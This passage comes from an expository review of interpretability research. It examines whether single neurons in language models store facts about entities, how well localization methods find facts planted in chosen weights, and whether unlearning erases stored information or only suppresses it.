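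Some entities share a neuron. The published list gives neuron 10473 in layer 2 for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, neuron 7726 in layer 1 for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and neuron 17460 in layer 2 for both Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one. The search records activations at the name, probably at its last token, so these neurons may respond to the words "Madrid", "Japan" and "Troy" rather than to the full names.

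That explanation doesn't fit every case. New Mexico ends with "Mexico", but its neuron is in layer 4, while Mexico's is in layer 1. Combining "New" with "Mexico" may take more layers. New York and New York City also have different neurons, although people often use the two names for the same place. So the list mixes neurons for a single entity with neurons that may be for a word or a group of related entities, and the two phrases per entity are too few to distinguish them.

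The most famous candidates for grandmother cells in the brain have the same ambiguity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron that responds to several associated people can still help identify each of them, but other neurons are needed to tell them apart.

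Sharing neurons between entities also limits what the reversal check can show about selectivity. The same neuron passed the check for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. Reversing it presumably damages facts about both the city and the club, but a comparison with an unrelated control entity would not detect this.

### Access to a subject and storage of its facts

Even if silencing the Obama neuron made the model fail on every question about him, the facts might still be in the model. The neuron could work like an entry in an index, which later layers use to look up his birthplace, party and wife. Yona and colleagues favor this view and describe the neurons as access points to facts stored in a distributed way elsewhere in the model.

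The neuron's simple output makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Later layers have to turn the same output vector into "Hawaii" for one question and "Michelle" for another. They might do this using associations in their own weights, in which case the neuron holds only an identity. Or the vector might contain a component for each property, which attention heads then extract, in which case the neuron would store some of the facts itself. The injection test would succeed in both cases.

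Other experiments support a division between identifying a subject and retrieving its facts. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) replaced the vector at one subject with the vector at another in four models, including the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. For example, the vector at "Japan" replaced the vector at "France" in "The capital of France is". For swaps in early and middle layers, the models gave the answer for the copied subject 90 to 100 percent of the time. Swaps at the last position of the prompt worked only about 2.4 percent of the time in those layers.

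Success in the first layers means little, because replacing the vector there is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The more informative result is that the last position took over from the subject's position only around layer 32 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers. A signal from layer 2 about the subject's identity therefore has many layers in which to bring in facts before the model's answer is set. Agarwal exchanged whole vectors, so the result can't show that one neuron carries the identity.

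In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, the smallest sets of layers sufficient for this usually contained several layers but skipped many others. In a worked example, the vector for "Angela Merkel" went from the input straight into layer 4, and the model still gave "German" as her mother tongue. If that model had an entity cell for Merkel in layer 2, it could recall this fact without that cell. The experiment didn't look for entity cells, but routing a name's vector past the layers that contain them would be a good test of whether they are necessary.

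The facts could even be present before any MLP neuron becomes active. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers in which the input vector for each subject came to hold all of its attributes, and the MLP learned only to select the requested one. When the researchers wrote new random facts into the input vectors and left the MLP unchanged, the model still retrieved many of the new facts. Removing neurons from such an MLP would destroy recall, even though none of them stores a fact. In a large model, a name like "Barack Obama" takes up several tokens, so no single input vector could hold all the facts about him, and early layers have to combine the tokens first.

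A failed answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its tests, yet failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly. When they could reason before answering, they failed on 11 to 12 percent. These models were intact, so a model with a reversed signal at a person's name could easily have the same problem.

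To separate access from storage, an experimenter could silence the Obama neuron and ask where the 44th president of the United States was born. If the model output "Hawaii" here but not when the question used his name, the neuron would be necessary for reaching the fact by name, but the fact would still be stored in the model. The experimenter would first have to check whether the description activates the same neuron.

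### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues applied the search to seven models, and the causal tests worked far better in Qwen2.5 than in the other models. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5, 123 neurons passed the reversal check, close to the 131 in the original. The table compares the original with models from four other families. The last column shows how often other forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron, where the researchers reported a rate.

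| Model | Passed the reversal check, of 200 | Of these, passed injection | Same neuron for other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | not given as a rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

In OLMo, injection worked for 62 percent of the neurons that reached that stage, slightly more than the 57 percent in Qwen2.5. The two models differ mainly in that far fewer OLMo neurons passed the first check. But reversing a neuron in OLMo also damaged answers about the control entity, so its neurons may have broader functions. In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the original 200 entities passed both tests.

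The results were mixed even within the Qwen family. Qwen3-8B also had candidate neurons in its early layers, but only 42 remained after both tests. Reversing the Obama neuron gave a noisy result in this model, so Yona and colleagues used London and Paris as their example, where the separation was clearer. Choosing the clearer pair is reasonable for showing that an effect can occur, but the result is little evidence of how common the effect is.

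They suggest that the training data could explain why the neurons stand out in Qwen2.5. The search method could also explain this, since it looks for one neuron per entity and would miss a model that identifies Obama with a combination of ten. The Google DeepMind team's evidence against a single Michael Jordan neuron in Pythia-2.8b is consistent with that explanation, although Pythia could instead have such a neuron and be able to recall the facts without it.

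No other team seems to have repeated the reversal and injection tests since April 2026. The most useful replication would also report what happens when the multiplier is set to zero for all 131 neurons, using several questions per entity that the model normally answers correctly.

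## Models whose facts were placed in known weights

Nobody knows which weights of Qwen2.5 hold Barack Obama's birthplace, so nobody can check whether the search for entity cells, or any other search, found the right ones. Comparing two search methods only measures whether they agree, and both may be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out this circularity in *LACUNA*. They avoid it, as others had, by choosing the weights before the model learns the information.

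Training normally adjusts every weight a little after each batch of text. In its simplest form, the update for a weight w is:

new w = w − η × m × g

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss, η is the step size, and m is normally 1 for every weight. To place information in chosen weights, experimenters set m to 0 for all the others while the model trains on text containing that information. Anything the model learns from that text must then come from changes in the chosen weights.

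The weights chosen to store the facts don't have to form whole neurons. An MLP neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, which form its input and output vectors. Some experimenters train whole output vectors, so the known location is a set of neurons. Others choose weights at random, so each neuron contains a few of them.

### Searching for the neurons that learned a sentence

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) placed facts in whole MLP output vectors. They used models trained on older text and 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly picked 0.1 or 1 percent of the output vectors in a fresh copy of the model and trained only those. They stopped when the average loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability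 of about 95 percent for each token.

They then tested whether five methods could find the trained neurons. One method zeroes one neuron at a time and measures the rise in loss. A second ranks neurons by activation times the length of the output vector, and a third is integrated gradients. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a multiplier for every neuron to reproduce the sentence with as few neurons as possible. Hard Concrete also pushes the multipliers toward 0 or 1.

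The table shows the share of trained neurons that each method found when 0.1 percent of neurons had been trained and each method selected the same number.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% |
| Zeroing one at a time | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
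| Activity | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All the methods did far better than chance, but in GPT-2 XL about six in seven of the neurons that integrated gradients selected were not among those trained on the sentence. Zeroing neurons one at a time did no better there, although it directly measures the effect of removing each neuron. So most of the neurons trained on a sentence didn't stand out when removed alone. Hard Concrete found over three times as many of them, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the method evaluating many neurons together. In GPT-2 Small, zeroing worked almost as well as the best methods. Only about 37 neurons were trained on each sentence there, so each may have mattered more.

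A perfect score may not be possible, because some of the trained neurons may not have changed during training. The gradient for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation is zero throughout the sentence keeps its old output vector. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some trained neurons may not contribute.

A method could also correctly identify the neurons the model needs and still do badly on this test. Training changes a neuron's output vector from v to v + Δ, and only Δ encodes the new sentence. Zeroing the neuron removes both v and Δ. Removing a neuron outside the trained set that the model needs for every English sentence may therefore do more damage than removing any trained neuron. To erase exactly the new sentence, an experimenter would have to subtract Δ from each trained neuron's output vector, leaving v.

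### Deleting text that models had memorized

Chang and colleagues also tested the five methods on text that the models had memorized in ordinary training, where the true location is unknown. They collected 105 passages that GPT-2 XL could continue almost word for word, including quotations, poems, software licenses and contact details, and 505 such passages for each of two Pythia models. For each passage, they zeroed the highest-scoring 0.5 percent of neurons in every layer except the lowest, about 1,500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They then measured how many tokens of the continuation the model still predicted correctly.

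The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the passage itself and on the other memorized passages.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, same passage | GPT-2 XL, others | Pythia-2.8b, same passage | Pythia-2.8b, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
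| Activity | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These models depend on the selected neurons to recite the passages. But even with the best method, the models still got more than 40 percent of the tokens right, and the methods that erased more usually did more damage elsewhere. In Pythia-2.8b, integrated gradients did 14 times as much damage to the target passage as to the others, compared with 5 times for Hard Concrete.

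Removing neurons from GPT-2 XL often damaged its recall of related passages. Removing the neurons for one mailing address harmed recall of other addresses, and removing those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible affected recall of the other two. Chang and colleagues do not settle whether the method picked some wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for several related texts.

They also used integrated gradients to choose neurons to remove from GPT-2 XL, and compared removing neurons from 47 layers with removing the same number from one layer. Removing them from 47 layers damaged the target passage more than removing them from any single layer except the lowest, where removal also badly damaged the other passages. Memorized passages therefore seem to depend on many layers. Facts may behave differently, because reproducing a passage's exact wording requires the model to get dozens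 of tokens right in a row.

### Silencing an answer and erasing what is stored

Unlearning methods train a model further so that it stops giving certain answers. This can work without removing the stored information. In the earlier example, the log-odds of "Dublin" are 5, with neurons A and B raising them and neuron C subtracting 2. If further training made C subtract 8, the log-odds would fall to −1 and the model would answer "Cork". A and B would still raise the log-odds of "Dublin" as much as before, so a small change to C could bring the answer back.

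Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied neurons for topics such as Harry Potter. In the final version of their study, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, they report that existing unlearning methods barely change these neurons' output vectors and mostly suppress their use. Damaging the vectors directly made the knowledge harder to extract with adversarial prompts, but the researchers had to infer what the vectors stored.

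In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and colleagues chose in advance which weights would learn each fact. The facts were details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers, from profiles of 1,200 imaginary people. The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the individual weights, with no overlap between groups. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers from this selection. They then trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of the profiles and ordinary text. Training on a profile could change only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. When they tried assigning 1 or 2 percent of the weights to each group, the models didn't learn the details well enough.

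The model had to forget details of people in three groups and keep details of people in the other three. To measure location, the researchers scored each weight by how the unlearning method had changed it. The location score is the probability that a random weight from the right groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported each unlearning method's best result.

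The table shows the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model. OracleGrad is a comparison method for which the researchers specified the weights to change.

| Method | What it may change | Tokens still right, details to forget | Tokens right, details to keep | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | one MLP matrix in each of five layers | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | parts chosen by their gradients | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
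| SimNPO | the whole model | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | only the right weights | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO lowered the average probability of the unwanted addresses to 0.9 percent, but its changes were barely more concentrated in the right weights than chance would produce. The results in the larger model were similar, at 0.512 for SimNPO and 0.911 for OracleGrad. OracleGrad's high score is expected because it was allowed to change only the right weights.

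A resurfacing test is more informative. The researchers trained each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of people, then prompted it 200 times about the people it was supposed to have forgotten. OracleGrad leaked the email addresses of the fewest people. SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. We would expect this if OracleGrad had erased the addresses and the other methods had mostly suppressed them. But on phone numbers and license numbers, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad, despite a location score of about 0.515. Lasting suppression therefore didn't always require changing the weights that stored the facts, at least against this simple attack.

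The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad and SimNPO train toward different objectives. SimNPO could also change every weight, and it did more harm to general ability. In the larger model, it lowered accuracy on a broad test of school and professional subjects by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad changed it by less than 2 points. A fairer control would be to run OracleGrad on an equally large set of weights where the facts were not placed.

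None of this locates the details in particular neurons, because nearly every MLP neuron in the chosen layers can hold part of every group's details. A neuron with 6,000 weights, for example, would have about 300 belonging to each group. In early trials, Boglioni and colleagues also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorized about as much as they did when individual weights were assigned.

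### The same procedure in the wrong neurons

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had already run a control of this kind, with whole output vectors instead of scattered weights. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights:

1. They trained the whole model on 90 percent of the questions.
2. They picked a random 10 percent of the MLP output vectors and trained only those on the remaining questions.
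3. They applied an unlearning method to those same vectors, or to a different random 10 percent.

They scored each result by how much the model retained as it forgot more, with 1 as the ideal score. With one common unlearning method in Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods and both models, the averages differed by at most 0.007. None of the 16 comparisons, which included a second measure, was close to statistically significant. With five runs per condition, a small benefit from using the right vectors could go undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

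Unlearning methods train on the model's final output, so they may suppress an answer even when restricted to the right vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore adjusted the chosen vectors to make each MLP layer's output resemble that of a model that had never seen the answers. Adjusting the wrong vectors produced about as close a match as adjusting the right ones.

This result fits the example in which C cancels the contributions of A and B. Changing other neurons can make a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned a fact, even though the neurons that learned it keep their weights. The result also extends the earlier finding that an edit's success is weak evidence of where a fact was stored. It is consistent with the resurfacing test, because Lee and colleagues measured what the unlearned models could output, not whether further training would restore the answers.

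The choice of weights to train can still matter when only a few are trained. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied 442 passages that GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights, had memorized in ordinary training. Training only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget these passages more thoroughly than training all the weights, with less effect on other text. Training a random 0.1 percent didn't work.

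Lee and colleagues allowed changes to 10 percent of the output vectors, about 46,000 neurons in Llama, which probably offers many ways to cancel an answer. A random 0.1 percent of a small model may offer too few. Still, the success of the high-gradient weights doesn't prove that they stored the passages. A small change to a high-gradient weight has a large effect on the objective, so these weights are useful for suppressing a passage wherever it is stored.

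### When deleting the right neurons harms the model

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that training only certain neurons on a text does not mean that deleting them will remove that text and nothing else. They trained a small model on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times to make the model memorize them. In each MLP layer, they reserved some neurons for the repeated stories. Training on the repeated stories could change only the reserved neurons' weights, and training on the other stories could change only the weights of the remaining MLP neurons.

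Deleting the reserved neurons made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the harm grew as training went on. The reserved neurons learned nothing directly from ordinary stories, but they were still active while the model processed them. Suppose the right next word in an ordinary story needs a logit of 5 and a reserved neuron adds 2. The other neurons then learn to add only 3, so deleting the reserved neuron leaves the logit at 3. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It makes a neuron necessary for predictions whose content it doesn't store, in a model where the experimenters controlled what every MLP neuron could learn from.

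The masking also made the model worse than a normally trained one at predicting new stories, even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories.

The researchers' remedy, which gives the study its name, changes which neurons are active as well as which ones learn. In their small model, 70 percent of the MLP neurons are shared and always active. The rest are "sinks", and each text activates only a fixed subset of them. The shared neurons can learn from every text, but they can't rely on a particular sink because it is usually off. After training, the researchers delete all the sinks.

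The resulting model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66 percent of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, while a normally trained model's loss was near zero, so the shared neurons had still learned part of those stories. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Isolating text in known neurons thus required changing how the model was trained, and the isolation was still incomplete.

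### How planted facts differ from ordinary ones

Planted information is a good test of search methods. If a method can't find neurons that an experimenter chose, its results in an ordinary model deserve less trust. Success is weaker evidence that the method works in ordinary models, because ordinary training may store facts in a way that is harder to detect. Encouragingly, Chang and colleagues found roughly the same ranking of methods on planted sentences and on text memorized in ordinary training.

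But planted information can't show where ordinary training puts facts. The experimenter picks the weights at random, so training can't store the facts where it otherwise would, such as in early MLPs at the subject's name. Recall also depends on weights other than the known ones. In *LACUNA*, for example, a model needs many other weights to process a name, identify the question as a request for an email address, and produce one.

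Ghosal and colleagues found that, in normally trained small models, removing neurons chosen by integrated gradients worked well for random strings of tokens but much less well for natural stories. They argue that memorized natural text shares mechanisms with general language ability. Planted personal details may therefore be easier to isolate than most ordinary facts, since an invented license number is closer to a random string, while a fact like Ireland's capital appears in many texts alongside related facts.

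Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to models in which every weight can learn. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store information in a very localized way.

### Facts that settled in a separate memory

A model can also have a separate memory for facts without an experimenter assigning facts to it. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026; not the Niu of the grammar study) trained small transformers on about 40,000 artificial facts. The main model had a memory of 128 "experts", each a small MLP with 320 hidden units, and a router that selected two of them for each lookup. The model did three lookups before answering. All its weights were trainable, so it could have stored the facts outside this memory.

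Most of the facts ended up in the memory. Switching off the memory's output reduced recall of single facts from 0.998 to 0.33. Niu then deleted random portions of the experts' weights, without retraining, and tested two-step questions, similar to asking which river runs through Ireland's capital. The model had not seen these particular combinations in training. The figures are averages over five trained models.

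| Expert weights deleted | Single facts right | Two-step questions right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| 25% | 0.997 | 0.524 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.116 | 0.001 |
| all | 0.020 | 0.001 |

Deleting a quarter of the weights had almost no effect on recall of single facts, but it did impair the model's ability to combine them. With half the weights deleted, the two-step score fell from 0.807 to 0.020. If each lookup failed independently, two in a row would succeed with a probability of about 0.63, and the score would have fallen only to about 0.50. More likely, the deletion weakened most facts, so the right answer could still rank first on a direct question while the signal was too weak or distorted for the next lookup. An ablation study that checks only direct questions would miss this damage.

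Deleting a random quarter of the weights also differs from deleting a quarter of the neurons or experts, because it removes some weights from nearly every neuron. Deleting whole experts can destroy some facts and spare others. When Niu suppressed the one expert that mattered most for a fact at every lookup, average recall of such facts fell to 0.169, while suppressing other experts left it at 0.988 or higher. So a known group of 320 neurons was necessary for most of these facts. But with 40,000 facts and 128 experts, an average expert would be used for about 300 facts.

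The router was just as necessary. It has about 98,000 weights, roughly 0.15 percent as many as the memory, and deleting it reduced recall of single facts to 0.013. The experts still held what they had learned, but the model could no longer select the right ones.

Niu also edited single facts by changing one neuron's output vector in the relevant expert. When an edit changed the direct answer, it also changed the answers to two-step questions as intended 78 to 92 percent of the time. In an ordinary transformer without the memory, edits to direct answers always succeeded but carried over to two-step questions at most 3 percent of the time. In the model with the memory, the two-step questions evidently used the same stored fact as the direct question. But an edit could also change 5 to 50 percent of the other facts in the same expert, so the edited neuron wasn't reserved for one fact.
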